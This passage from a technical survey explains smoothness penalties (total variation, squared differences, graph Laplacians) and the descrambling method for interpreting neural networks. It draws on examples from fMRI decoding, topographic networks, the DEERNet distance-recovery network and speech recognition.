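| Total variation | 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4 |

A ridge penalty halves every weight, so the row stays just as jagged relative to its size. A penalty on the squared differences between neighbouring weights removes most of the noise but turns the step into a slope. A total variation penalty recovers the two flat blocks exactly, except that it shifts each block's value half a unit towards the other's.

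Squared differences penalise a sharp edge more than a gradual one, while total variation penalises both equally. If the weights rise by 5, the squared-difference penalty is 25 for a single jump and 5 for five steps of 1, whereas the total variation is 5 either way. Small wiggles up and down add to the total variation without contributing to the overall rise, so the penalty removes them from the fit.

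A penalty on squared differences acts as a filter, much as ridge does in the previous section, but on patterns along the row. In a long row, a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 has a squared first difference of 4 per weight, so its filter factor is 1/(1 + 4λ), or 20% for λ = 1. For second differences, the factor is 1/(1 + 16λ), or about 6% for λ = 1. Both penalties leave a constant pattern unchanged.

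### Hidden units have no neighbours

Smoothness penalties assume that the index has a real order. Neighbouring times, frequencies and positions usually have related effects, and the penalty builds that knowledge into the fit. In DEERNet's first matrix, this is a reason to smooth across the columns, which correspond to points in time, but not across the rows, which correspond to hidden units.

Reordering the weights (0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5) as (0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5) raises their total variation from 5 to 25 and the sum of squared differences between neighbours from 25 to 125. If these are weights to six hidden units, and the next layer's columns are reordered to match, the network still computes the same function. The penalty therefore depends on how the units are numbered, and any order it produces among them is an artefact of the penalty.

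Training can lower such a penalty by placing similar units side by side, which changes only how the units are numbered. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) describes methods that do this after training, rearranging a finished network's units into a map without changing its representations. Training can also make neighbouring units more alike than the task requires, which changes the function the network computes. Because ReLU allows rescaling between layers, training can also shrink one layer's weights tenfold, which cuts that layer's squared penalty by a factor of 100 without making anything smoother. A ridge penalty on both layers limits this, as does a measure of smoothness that ignores scale.

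### Decoding brain images

The fullest evidence on these penalties comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), where the order is not in doubt. fMRI records a signal related to blood flow in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. A linear decoder gives each voxel a weight and predicts what the person was looking at from the weighted sum, so its weights form a picture of the brain. Because there are far more voxels than images, the fit needs a penalty.

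Michel, Gramfort and colleagues (2011) introduced total variation to this problem in *Total variation regularization for fMRI-based prediction of behaviour*. They call a map interpretable if its "non-zero weights are grouped into connected clusters", because they expect the brain to organise information in regions. Beer and colleagues' broader definition requires parameters with a plain meaning, the relevant predictors and no others, and a result that makes sense given what is already known. Both definitions build in an expectation about the answer. Total variation is almost bound to yield maps that are interpretable by the first definition, however the brain organises information.

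The simulation by Michel and colleagues has the same weakness, because its true weights formed uniform cubes with sharp sides, the shape that total variation assumes. They created 100 images of 12 × 12 × 12 voxels in which four small cubes, with weights of 0.5 or −0.5, determined the target. Only total variation recovered the cubes. The elastic net, which combines lasso and ridge, found parts of them, and support vector regression, a linear method that also penalises the sum of squared weights, spread its weights over every voxel.

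A harder test used real data from ten volunteers, who looked at objects in three sizes, with four different objects in each of two categories. One task was to predict the size, either from new images of the same person or for a person who was not in the training data. Another was to identify which of four objects a new person was viewing, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Task and measure | Support vector method | Elastic net or sparse logistic regression | Total variation |
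|---|---|---|---|
| Size, same person (explained variance) | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Size, new person (explained variance) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Object, new person (accuracy) | 48.3% | 42.5% | 46.7% |

The advantage is clearest for size in a new person, where both differences are statistically significant. This makes sense because brains differ slightly in layout, and a broad region is more likely to overlap between two people than a single voxel. Within one person, the advantage over the elastic net is not significant, and for object identity the support vector method did as well. The team fixed λ at 0.05 after checking a range of values on the new-person size task itself, but tuned the other methods within the training data. This probably made little difference, because accuracy hardly changed as λ varied by a factor of a thousand.

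Increasing λ did change the maps, gathering the weights into fewer clusters. At the chosen setting, the three main clusters had 25, 103 and 193 voxels and lay in the visual cortex, as the team had expected from earlier work. The elastic net kept 21 scattered voxels. Varoquaux, Kowalski and Thirion (2016) explain in *Social-sparsity brain decoders* that sparsity alone scatters the selected voxels because neighbouring voxels carry nearly the same signal. A lasso penalty therefore picks one voxel from each neighbourhood and drops the rest.

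The representative it picks can depend on the sample, so stability is a separate question from accuracy. Hadj-Selem, Löfstedt and colleagues (2016), in *Continuation of Nesterov's Smoothing for Regression with Structured Sparsity in High-Dimensional Neuroimaging*, tested stability on anatomical scans of 199 people, 80 of whom had mild cognitive impairment and later developed Alzheimer's disease. The decoder used 286,214 voxels to predict a score of cognitive decline 800 days after the scan. The team fitted it five times, leaving out a different fifth of the people each time.

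Adding total variation improved prediction little, raising the explained variance by only 0.02 when added to lasso, but it made the maps more repeatable. A few voxels in the hippocampus, which Alzheimer's disease damages early, appeared in at most three of the five maps with the elastic net alone, while voxels there appeared in all five once total variation was added. The maps would agree less across independent samples, because any two of the five training sets shared most of their people.

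Total variation is slow to minimise because it has no derivative where neighbouring weights are equal. Hadj-Selem and colleagues found that even when the objective was within 0.01 of its minimum, the weight map's correlation with the final map was only 0.45.

GraphNet is easier to minimise than total variation because squared differences are differentiable everywhere. Varoquaux and colleagues compared it with total variation plus lasso on 14 pairs of visual categories in five people. Total variation predicted best on average and gave less scattered maps than GraphNet, but took about four times as long. The team's own method, social sparsity, shrinks each weight according to the combined size of that weight and its six neighbours. It was nearly as accurate as total variation and about twelve times as fast. A support vector machine was the fastest and least accurate method. All four performed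 about equally at predicting gender from anatomical scans.

Two other comparisons, both summarised by Beer and colleagues, had similar results. Baldassarre and colleagues (2012) found that total variation plus lasso was more accurate than lasso, the elastic net, GraphNet or total variation alone, and produced the most stable maps. In the other comparison, on the progression of Alzheimer's disease, the spatial penalties beat ridge, lasso and the elastic net. So where the features lie on a real spatial grid, smoothing makes maps easier to read and reproduce without reducing accuracy, and sometimes improves it. A later section discusses whether a decoder's weights show where the information lies.

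### When smoothing erases real structure

If the brain or a network contains sharp structure, a smoothness penalty can remove it along with the noise. Penalising squared differences does this, as the flattened step in the worked example shows. Total variation avoids the problem for one kind of sharp structure, namely broad, level regions with abrupt borders.

Width matters because total variation penalises the jumps at the edges of a run of weights, however wide the run is. If a run of n weights has height h and the long stretches on either side are zero, the fit lowers the run to h − λ/n. With λ = 3, a run of six weights at 2.5 keeps a height of 2, but a single weight of 2.5 falls to zero. The penalty shrinks a lone important voxel, or a hidden unit that differs from all its neighbours, just as it would shrink noise.

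Total variation distorts gradual change in a different way. For the noiseless slope (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5), it returns (1.25, 1.25, 2, 3, 3.75, 3.75) with λ = 3, adding a flat stretch at each end that is not in the data. A penalty on second differences would leave the slope unchanged but blur a step. Choosing between the two penalties therefore requires knowing beforehand whether to expect slopes or steps.

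Prediction error is only a weak check on the choice of penalty. Neighbouring voxels can be as hard to tell apart as the two thermometers in the previous section, so the penalty can erase a real border without a visible loss of accuracy. In Varoquaux and colleagues' maps for distinguishing faces from houses, a region known to respond to places should appear on both sides of the brain. On the left, it was weak under total variation, spotty under GraphNet and absent under social sparsity, which produced the tidiest maps.

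A practical check is to refit with a weaker penalty, see which borders and isolated weights reappear, and test whether they also reappear in a fit to new data.

### Smooth weights inside a network

"Smoothing" also has an older, different meaning in neural networks. In the 1990s, John Moody and colleagues derived smoothing regularisers that combine the sizes of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. These regularisers were meant to make the network's output change smoothly with its input, and they do not compare neighbouring units.

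Depth provides a real order. Haber and Ruthotto (2019), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, study networks in which each layer adds a small change to a running list of numbers:

Y_{j+1} = Y_j + hσ(Y_j K_j + b_j)

With a small step h, this is the standard way to solve a differential equation step by step, with the layer number j as time. They show that the equation is stable, so that small disturbances of the input do not grow out of control, if the weight matrix K changes slowly enough and none of its eigenvalues has a positive real part. They therefore propose penalties that favour smooth change in K from layer to layer.

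The same entry can be compared across successive matrices here because every layer reads from and adds to the same coordinates. The smoothness penalties were meant to improve stability, but they could also let an interpretation of one matrix carry over to the next with small corrections. They don't make the first matrix easier to interpret, because relabelling the coordinates in every layer at once doesn't change the size of the differences between layers.

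In *Smooth Model Compression without Fine-Tuning*, Runkel, Kuete Meli and colleagues (2025) smooth weights across each layer's output channels, whose order is arbitrary. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, on the small images of CIFAR-10 with one of three penalties: the nuclear norm, absolute first differences or absolute second differences. The first-difference penalty is total variation along the list of channels.

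Accuracy was 94.14% without a penalty and 94.51% with a weak first-difference penalty. At the strongest setting it fell to 91.89% for first differences and 92.28% for second differences, whereas a strong nuclear-norm penalty reduced it to 74%. The smoothed matrices were easier to compress. The 100 largest singular values of a layer made up less than 45% of the total without smoothing, but more than 60% with the strongest first-difference penalty and more than 70% with the strongest second-difference penalty. Truncating the SVD could then remove 70% of the parameters, without retraining, and accuracy still reached up to 91%.

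The 64 filters of an early layer change gradually from one to the next when plotted in order, but this pattern depends on the order of the channels. Shuffling the channels consistently throughout the network would remove the pattern without changing the network's function. The singular values are also concentrated, which leaves fewer directions to inspect. This concentration would remain after the shuffle, because reordering rows or columns doesn't change the singular values. Runkel and colleagues aimed to compress the network and did not test whether those directions, or the channels, were meaningful.

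### Units placed on a sheet

Hidden units have no inherent order, so topographic networks assign each one a place on a two-dimensional sheet and reward similarity between neighbours. This imitates the brain, where neighbouring cells tend to do similar things.

Deb and colleagues arrange a layer's output units in a rectangle. The weights from any one input then form an image on the sheet, and the loss compares each such image with a blurred copy of itself:

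L_topo = −(average cosine similarity between each image and its blurred copy)

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so shrinking them doesn't reduce a penalty based on it. Smooth weights also give neighbouring units similar responses. If two units have incoming weights w_i and w_j, their preactivations for an input x, ignoring biases, differ by (w_i − w_j)·x, which is at most ‖w_i − w_j‖‖x‖ in magnitude. But units with quite different weights can still respond alike to the inputs that actually occur, so requiring smooth outputs is a weaker constraint than requiring smooth weights.

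In an image network trained this way, units that prefer faces, bodies or scenes formed patches. The face and body maps had a similarity of 0.79, while the face and scene maps were opposed, at −0.41, much as in the human visual cortex. In a language model, units clustered by how much of the preceding text affected them, though one cluster fitted neither of the two known types. Accuracy on ImageNet images dropped by 3% when the loss was applied in the same places as in an earlier topographic network, compared with 6% for that network. The strongest setting reduced accuracy by 25%.

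*TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) penalises activations instead of weights. For the units in a neighbourhood, r contains the correlation between each pair's activations, and d contains the inverse of each pair's distance. The loss is ½(1 − corr(r, d)), which is lowest when the closest units have the most similar activations. The researchers assign units to positions at random, separately in each layer, because otherwise the network lowers the loss by passing one spatial pattern from layer to layer. A position therefore has no meaning before training, and any meaning it gains comes from both the loss and the text.

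The team compared each unit's responses to verbs and nouns, then computed Moran's I, which measures how alike neighbouring values are. It was 0.48 for TopoLM and 0.11 for the same model trained without the topographic loss. They then blurred the activations to imitate the coarse resolution of fMRI, which raised the scores to 0.81 and 0.60. The unblurred scores are better evidence that training organised the units, because blurring raised the ordinary model's score above TopoLM's unblurred score. TopoLM scored 0.71 on a test of grammar, against the ordinary model's 0.76, and 0.68 on a set of language-understanding tasks, against 0.65.

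Clusters can also form without reflecting the distinction a reader is looking for. *Topoformer* (2025) creates spatial order in a language model by restricting which units connect, with no smoothness loss. When Rathi and colleagues gave such a model the same verbs and nouns, neighbouring units had similar values (Moran's I was 0.66, higher than TopoLM's), but only about 11% of the units responded significantly differently to verbs than to nouns.

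These networks develop a readable map of regions. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) checked whether single units become readable too. They trained an image transformer with a plain penalty on squared differences between the weights of neighbouring units, at three strengths and from three random starts each. A score for how selectively a unit responds to one class of image barely changed, from 0.234 without the penalty to 0.236 with the strongest one. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

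Tests on groups of units gave a more positive result. For each class, the team took the 16 units that it activated most and copied their activations into the network while it processed an image of another class. Without the penalty, this changed the network's output 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units. With the strongest penalty, the ratio was 2.79. Ranka and colleagues describe these groups as spatial clusters, but the average distance between their members fell only from 10.60 to 9.95 grid steps, compared with 10.62 for random units. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the highly significant result comes from counting 20 classes in each of three training runs as 60 independent cases. A comparison by training run gave p = 0.08.

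A drawback of giving each layer its own sheet is that a position in one layer is unrelated to the same position in the next. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) puts the units for vision, sound and language on one shared sheet, at fixed coordinates that the designer still chooses, and again smooths their activations.

Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, do not use an assigned grid. Their training objective encourages each input to activate features that are close together, and each feature to respond to inputs that are close together. The distances are derived from the data and the features themselves. If the inputs lie on a circle, as head directions do, the features have to divide it into unbroken arcs, and each feature's neighbours are the features for neighbouring directions.

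## Smoothness of a layer's outputs

Amey and colleagues argue that "an interpretable matrix need not itself be smooth", because it only has to produce intelligible signals. They therefore look for smoothness in a layer's outputs, using a method called descrambling that they apply after training.

### A jagged matrix with smooth outputs

The table shows a weight matrix with four outputs and two inputs, followed by the outputs for two different input vectors.

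| Output | Weight on input 1 | Weight on input 2 | Value for x = (1, 1) | Value for x = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The weights in each column of W jump up and down. With D as the second-difference matrix, the first column gives 9 and −9 and the second gives −9 and 9, so ‖DW‖² is 324. But if the two inputs are equal in every example, as they would be for two perfect thermometers side by side, every output is a multiple of (1, 2, 3, 4). This is a straight line with second differences of zero, so ‖DWX‖² is 0. This kind of smoothness depends on both the matrix and the data, because an input that never occurs in the data, such as (1, 0), still gives a jagged output.

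Descrambling adds a change of coordinates P on the output side. This gives three criteria that are easy to confuse:

| Criterion | What the search varies | What has to be smooth |
|---|---|---|
| ‖DW‖², added to the training loss | The weights W | The columns of W |
| ‖DPW‖², after training | The coordinates P | The columns of PW |
| ‖DPWX‖², after training | The coordinates P | The output signals for the training inputs |

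Only the penalty in the first row changes the network. The other two differ in how they treat the data, which becomes clear when the last criterion is written out:

‖DPWX‖² = tr(DPW · XX^T · W^T P^T D^T)

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, XX^T is a multiple of the identity, and the criterion equals ‖DPW‖² up to a constant factor. Otherwise, the criterion gives most weight to the input directions that vary most, and none to directions that never occur. Smooth columns guarantee smooth outputs for any data, but the converse does not hold, so Amey and colleagues call smoothness of the outputs the weaker requirement.

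### Descrambling step by step

The procedure starts with a trained network and a chosen layer k. Running the training inputs through the network up to that layer gives a matrix of preactivations, S = W_k F_{k−1} ⋯ F_1 W_1 X, with one column per input. The next step inserts P^-1 P, which equals the identity, directly after the weight matrix:

y = F_n W_n ⋯ F_k P^-1 P W_k ⋯ F_1 W_1 x

A reader now looks at the signals PS and the matrix PW_k instead of S and W_k. The task is to find the P that minimises ‖DPS‖².

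Without a restriction on P, the answer would be P = 0, since a signal of zeros is perfectly smooth. P should be linear, so that it treats sums of signals consistently, and invertible, so that no information is lost. It should also be able to reorder units, because their arbitrary order is part of the problem, and vary continuously, because searching over separate reorderings is hard. Amey and colleagues set these requirements and choose rotations, which keep the length of every signal and so exclude P = 0. Swapping two units is a rotation only if one of them also changes sign, but that makes little difference to a reader.

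The same P must work for every signal in the training set. Smoothing a single signal would be trivial, because a rotation can turn (3, 4) into the flat signal (3.54, 3.54). Smoothing many signals at once is much harder, and Amey and colleagues expect coordinates that do this to also be physically meaningful.

A computer cannot simply adjust the entries of P one at a time, since the result would stop being a rotation. The team therefore uses the Cayley transform, which builds P from another matrix:

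P = (I − Q)(I + Q)^-1, with Q^T = −Q

Every Q of this antisymmetric form gives a rotation, so the search can freely change the entries above the diagonal of Q. For two units there is one such entry, q, and P is a rotation by the angle θ, where q = tan(θ/2). Setting q = 0 leaves the signals unchanged, and q = 1 rotates them by 90 degrees. For 80 units, Q has 3,160 free entries. The team prefers this method to the matrix exponential, the more common way of generating rotations, because this method's derivatives take less computation and it is numerically more stable.

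A standard gradient-based optimiser then searches for the best Q. In the gradient formula that Amey and colleagues derive, the data enter only through SS^T. For a layer of 80 units, this is an 80 × 80 matrix regardless of the number of training inputs, and it can be computed in batches. *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling* (Sule, Spencer and Czaja, 2023) shows that an eigendecomposition also gives the minimum exactly. This raises the question of how much of the smooth pattern comes from D, which the next section discusses.

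The chosen D treats the signal as periodic, with the last point next to the first. It takes the Fourier transform, multiplies each frequency component by minus its squared frequency, and transforms back. Shifting all signals around the circle by the same number of places does not change the measured smoothness, so the starting point of a descrambled hidden axis is arbitrary.

The new coordinates are a way of reading the network, and P is not merged into its weights. One can multiply P and W_k into a single matrix, but the next layer cannot absorb P^-1 because the nonlinear function F_k is applied in between. For example, rotating the preactivations (2, −2) by 45 degrees gives about (2.83, 0). ReLU leaves these values unchanged, so rotating back gives (2, −2), whereas the original network gives (2, 0). The inverse rotation has to be applied before F_k, where it cancels P.

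### What DEERNet has to compute

The main test case is DEERNet, the network from the first section, which has 256 inputs, 256 outputs and about 80 hidden units. Its input comes from double electron–electron resonance (DEER), in which the interaction between two magnetic tags on a molecule makes a signal oscillate. The frequency is proportional to 1/r³, where r is the distance between the tags.

A sample contains many copies of the molecule in slightly different shapes. The recorded signal Γ(t) is a mixture of the oscillations γ(r, t) for all distances, weighted by how common each distance is:

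Γ(t) = ∫ p(r) γ(r, t) dr

The experimenter wants to recover the distribution p from a known Γ, which is an ill-posed problem of the kind Tikhonov regularisation was designed to solve. The integral averages over distances, so rapid changes in p barely affect Γ, and a little noise in Γ can produce large false peaks in the recovered p.

Regularised fitting was the established solution when Worswick, Spencer and colleagues (2018) tried neural networks instead in *Deep neural network processing of DEER data*. They trained the networks on large databases of simulated signals, for which the correct distribution is known, and found them unexpectedly accurate on real measurements. Biologists still use both approaches. For example, *A biased allosteric modulator functions as a molecular glue* averages the distance distributions from DEERNet and Tikhonov regularisation.

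For descrambling, Amey and colleagues trained DEERNet on 100,000 simulated signals with realistic noise and a slowly varying background. In the simplest version, a tanh-shaped function is applied between W_1 and W_2, and a second function after W_2 keeps the output positive because p is a probability density. The network learned to regularise the problem without being given a method, and the team wanted to know how it did so.

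### Three filters in the first layer

The raw first matrix looks like noise. After descrambling, PW_1 shows interlocking waves, which suggested to Amey and colleagues that the layer rearranges frequencies. They checked by taking Fourier transforms on both sides of the matrix. If F_+ is the transform and F_− its inverse, then

F_+ y = (F_+ PW_1 F_−) F_+ x

Here y is the layer's descrambled output. Each entry of the matrix in brackets measures how strongly one input frequency contributes to one output frequency.

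The transformed matrix shows that the layer performs three operations. It almost entirely removes high input frequencies, which contain mostly noise. It also acts as a notch filter, almost entirely removing a narrow band around zero frequency that contains the slowly varying background. Between these two ranges, the large entries of the matrix lie along a cubic curve, so the output frequency is roughly the cube root of the input frequency.

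The curve may come from the cubic law relating frequency to distance. If one pair of tags is twice as far apart as another, their frequencies differ by a factor of eight. Taking the cube root of the frequency axis reduces that factor to two, the same as the factor between the distances. Amey and colleagues say only that the layer appears to account for the cubic law in this way. All three operations are linear, so one matrix can perform them all.

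### Chebyshev-like outputs in the second layer

Only the input side of the second matrix is scrambled, so the team inserted a new P^-1 P after the tanh function this time and combined P^-1 with W_2. They minimised both the roughness of the activations entering the layer and the roughness of W_2 along the hidden axis. For this layer, then, they penalised roughness in the weights as well as in the signals.

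The descrambled matrix maps fast oscillations to short distances and slow oscillations to long ones, as the physics requires. Its rows are nearly orthogonal, and so are its columns, which motivated a singular value decomposition. The input directions are slightly distorted sine waves, so the first layer appears to send information to the second as a set of separate frequencies, much as a radio band carries several stations at once.

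The output directions resemble Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of curves that oscillate between −1 and 1. The second is 2x² − 1, and each later one has one more zero crossing. Amey and colleagues do not know why the network arrived at these curves, but they think the curves explain how it regularises. The layer uses only polynomials of low degree, far below what a grid of 256 points could represent, so its outputs cannot contain very narrow wiggles. A ridge penalty suppresses unstable directions in a similar way. The final nonlinear function turns combinations of these curves into the peaks expected of a distance distribution.

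Only the sine waves, which lie on the hidden side, depend on the choice of P. The Chebyshev-like curves would be the same without descrambling.

### A replica built by hand

To check their interpretation, Amey and colleagues built a replacement for the network from standard signal-processing parts. They replaced the first layer with two digital filters, one that removes high frequencies and one that removes frequencies around zero. Each filter replaces a sample with a weighted sum of nearby samples. The cube root and the conversion to distances are both linear, so a single matrix T performs both.

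The team did not take T from the network's weights. They generated many distance distributions, calculated the noise-free signal for each from the integral above, and put the signals into the columns of a matrix A and the distributions into the columns of B. They then minimised

‖TA − B‖² + λ‖T‖²

This is the ridge problem from the second section. The team chose λ with the L-curve method. They plotted the misfit against the solution size for many values of λ and picked the value at the corner of the curve, where reducing either quantity further would greatly increase the other.

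On a simulated signal with a known answer, the replica removed the noise and background and recovered the distribution reasonably well. Amey and colleagues report that it performed similarly to the network on a large database, although they occasionally had to adjust the filter bands. They found a physical explanation for each adjustment.

The replica shows that filtering followed by a regularised linear transform is enough for the task. It is weaker evidence that the network works this way, because regularised fitting solved the same problem before DEERNet existed, and two accurate methods will agree wherever both are right. A stricter test would compare the errors of the replica and the network on the same signals, or replace one layer of the network with the corresponding part of the replica and leave the rest unchanged. The team found the same structure in all 100 separately trained networks,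 which is better support for the interpretation.

### A third layer

Amey and colleagues also descrambled a DEERNet with three weight matrices. The first again acted as a set of filters and the last as a conversion from time to distance. When the team fed sine waves into the descrambled middle matrix, it reversed the phase of only some frequencies, which has no obvious use in measuring distances.

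They explain this geometrically, treating the required transform as a matrix that preserves lengths in a suitable sense. Such matrices are either rotations, with determinant 1, or rotations combined with a reflection, with determinant −1. No continuous path within these matrices connects the two families. If random initial weights put the network near the wrong family, gradient descent could not reach the other, and the middle layer might supply the missing reflection. The team predicted that the middle matrix would have a negative determinant and found that it did.

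This test is weak because a random square matrix has a negative determinant half the time. The argument also assumes that the weight matrix must preserve lengths throughout training, but nothing in the training procedure enforces this. Without that constraint, the determinant can go from positive to negative by passing through zero. Repeating the test on many networks, and recording which ones started with the wrong determinant sign, would show whether the layer plays this role.

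### A denoiser for which smoothness was the wrong criterion

Smoothness suits DEERNet because its signals run along a time axis. The speech denoiser from the first section instead receives eight successive blocks of 129 frequencies. A voice can be strong at one frequency and nearly silent at the next, so there is no reason to expect smooth signals inside the denoiser.

The team averaged the first matrix over the eight blocks and found that it suppressed some input frequencies and passed on combinations of others. If a layer mostly strengthens or weakens individual frequencies, its matrix should be close to diagonal once its outputs are in the same order as its inputs. The team therefore looked for the rotation P that maximises the sum of the squared diagonal entries of PW. For example, rotating the outputs of the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (−1, 0) by 90 degrees gives a diagonal matrix with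 entries 1 and 3, which makes it easy to see that the layer keeps the first frequency unchanged and triples the second.

This criterion applies to the matrix rather than the signals, so it departs from the principle behind the DEERNet analysis. It is also demanding, because rotating the outputs never changes W^T W, so PW can be exactly diagonal only if the columns of W are already orthogonal.

In the denoiser, only about 50% of the matrix's norm reached the main diagonal. This figure alone is weak evidence about the network, because the best rotation of a large square matrix of independent random numbers would bring about 85% of the norm there, although a matrix dominated by a few singular values would reach less. The remaining weights are more informative. They were concentrated on other diagonals, which connect the same frequency in different time blocks, and a random matrix would not show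 this pattern. The layer therefore seems to apply a gentle low-pass filter to each block and also to average or cancel each frequency across time. Amey and colleagues leave the purpose of the second operation to specialists in signal processing.

Amey and colleagues call the amount of expertise they needed "discomfiting" and concede that the interlocking waves in DEERNet's first layer may still mean nothing to a non-specialist. They defend this as progress, because nobody could interpret the original matrix. They advise using other methods to find out what each layer does, then descrambling it to learn how. Choosing the criterion also requires expertise, as the denoiser shows, because someone has to know what kind of order to expect before the search begins.

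### Linking units during training

Descrambling leaves the network alone, so it can only find order that a rotation can reveal. A penalty on activations during training can create such order. Tong, van Dijk and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Spectral Regularization for Neural Network Interpretability*, connect the units of a layer in a graph and add a penalty for differences between linked units:

α ν^T L ν = α Σ (ν_i − ν_j)², with the sum running over all linked pairs

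The vector ν contains the layer's activations for one input, and α sets the strength of the penalty. L is the graph Laplacian from the previous section, here applied to activations instead of weights. For three units in a line, its rows are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). Activations of (1, 3, 2) then have a penalty of 4 + 1 = 5.

The eigenvectors of L are patterns of activation across the graph. On a ring they are waves whose eigenvalues grow with the square of the frequency. The penalty multiplies each pattern's squared strength by its eigenvalue and adds up the results, so it suppresses rapid alternation between neighbours most. Tong and colleagues point out that replacing the eigenvalues with other weights can favour other patterns.

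The designer chooses the graph, and the experiments show how much the results depend on that choice. In the simplest experiment, artificial data formed three large clusters, each containing two smaller ones. The team gave an autoencoder a hidden layer of six units, linked in three pairs. After training, each pair responded to one large cluster, and the difference between its two units' outputs identified the smaller cluster. The result is easy to interpret, but the team had already built the correct numbers of groups and subgroups into the graph, and it describes the experiment as a sanity check.

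The graph is more convincing when used with fewer assumptions, as in the team's capsule network, which represents each of the ten handwritten digits with its own group of 16 units. Normally, unit 5 might control the slant of one digit and the size of another. Linking units with the same number across all ten groups made them take on the same role, without specifying that role in advance. For example, one set of linked units controlled line thickness for every digit.

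When the structure of the data is unknown, Tong and colleagues use a simple graph, such as a line or ring, and add a "spectral bottleneck" that forces each input to activate approximately one localised bump on the graph. They tried this on protein measurements from developing T cells, which start out alike and later split into two types, marked by the proteins CD4 and CD8. Different units represented different stages, and the activity of one unit distinguished the two final types. This matched known biology, and the team acknowledges that other methods could also have analysed these data.

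For image classification, the researchers arranged 64 units in an 8 × 8 grid. Smoothing made the activations look more like pictures. When the next layers treated the grid as an image and applied convolutions to it, most digits acquired their own region, though the digit 4 did not. When a digit was misclassified, the highlighted region tended to match the digit it resembled. The researchers attribute the compact regions to both the convolutions and the smoothness penalty.

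Other researchers derive the links from data. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) applies a Laplacian penalty to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few learned directions. The graph links neurons in the language model, and the penalty encourages each learned direction to have similar values on linked neurons. Some neurons have far more links than others and would otherwise dominate the penalty, so the method scales down each neuron's contribution according to the number and strength of its links.

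The change of coordinates can also be learned during training. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, the units on the shared sheet are the outputs of a trainable linear map from each transformer layer, so, as with descrambling, the smooth axes are not the network's original units.

### Ways to satisfy the penalty without readable order

Like a squared smoothness penalty on weights, the Laplacian penalty can fall without the pattern of activations becoming any smoother. Training can shrink all the layer's activations and enlarge the next layer's weights to compensate. Descrambling avoids this because it uses rotations, which preserve length.

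In *Improving Interpretability and Regularisation in Deep Learning*, speech researchers Wu, Gales and colleagues (2018) multiply each activation by the square root of the sum of its squared outgoing weights before applying the penalty during training. They introduced this scaling to reflect how much each unit affects the next layer. It also prevents the network from lowering the penalty just by shrinking an activation and enlarging its outgoing weights by the same factor, since the product does not change.

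Too strong a penalty can also make all units alike. Tong and colleagues trained an autoencoder on pictures of a rotating teapot, with 20 hidden units in a ring. Without the penalty, the order of the units looked random. Values of α between 0.0001 and 0.001 gave smooth waves around the ring. From 0.01 upwards, all units had the same activation, so the layer effectively contained a single unit.

In *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity*, Truong and Hasson (2025) found a third way to satisfy a penalty on activations. They arranged units of an image network in an 11 × 11 grid and compared two penalties, one that reduced the distance between neighbouring units' incoming weights and one that increased the correlation between neighbours' activations. They trained ten networks at each of six penalty strengths, on handwritten digits and on small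 photographs (CIFAR-10).

The penalty on weights produced smooth activation maps, whereas under the penalty on activations, neighbouring values alternated between high and low more than in an ordinary network. Training with the activation penalty made some pairs of units almost perfectly correlated and left the rest largely unrelated. At the highest penalty strength on handwritten digits, 21% of all pairs had a correlation near 1, compared with 12% under the weight penalty. Neighbouring units were more strongly correlated under the weight penalty, even though that penalty does not include activations.

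This result suggests that requiring only similar outputs, the weaker requirement, leaves more ways to meet the target without producing an orderly map. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of penalising activations rather than weights, because the two penalties also measure similarity differently. Correlation ignores scale, so two neighbouring units can have a correlation of 1 while one is always five times as active as the other, and a map of their values will still look jagged. Truong and Hasson obtained smooth maps from activations when they also penalised similarity between distant units. The weight penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 more, to 74% to 77%, compared with 77% to 78% for the activation penalty and 78% with neither.

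### Smooth activations in speech recognition

Smoothing was also used in larger speech recognition systems, mainly to improve accuracy. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) treated the 512 activations of a layer as an image of 16 by 32 pixels. They penalised the squared difference between each pixel and the average of its eight neighbours, a two-dimensional version of the penalty on second differences. This cut word errors in their early systems by 5% to 10% in relative terms, but they did not try to interpret the images.

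Wu and colleagues used the same filter on grids of 32 by 32 units and compared it with a penalty that ties each part of the grid to particular speech sounds, or phones. They gave each phone a position on the grid, with similar phones close together, and trained nearby units to respond when that phone occurred. The table shows the percentage of words each network got wrong. The standard network already had a ridge penalty.

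| Test data | Standard | Smooth activations | Assigned positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Broadcast news | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Telephone calls in Javanese | 58.2 | 57.9 | 57.2 |

Smoothing had little effect on accuracy in these tests and a limited effect on readability. For the vowel "aa", the network with assigned positions showed a bright area at the place reserved for that sound, and an observer could recognise the sound from the picture. The smoothed network showed soft patches with no evident meaning. DEERNet's smooth signals were easier to interpret because the team could relate them to time, frequency and distance, whereas a position on the speech network's grid had no meaning until Wu and colleagues assigned it a sound.

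## Whether a smooth pattern belongs to the network or to the criterion

Descrambling returns an answer for any matrix, so the waves in DEERNet's hidden layer are not by themselves evidence of what the network learned. The exact solution by Sule and colleagues lets us separate the contribution of the second-difference matrix D from that of the layer.

### The exact solution

With S for the preactivations and P for the change of coordinates, the descrambling objective is

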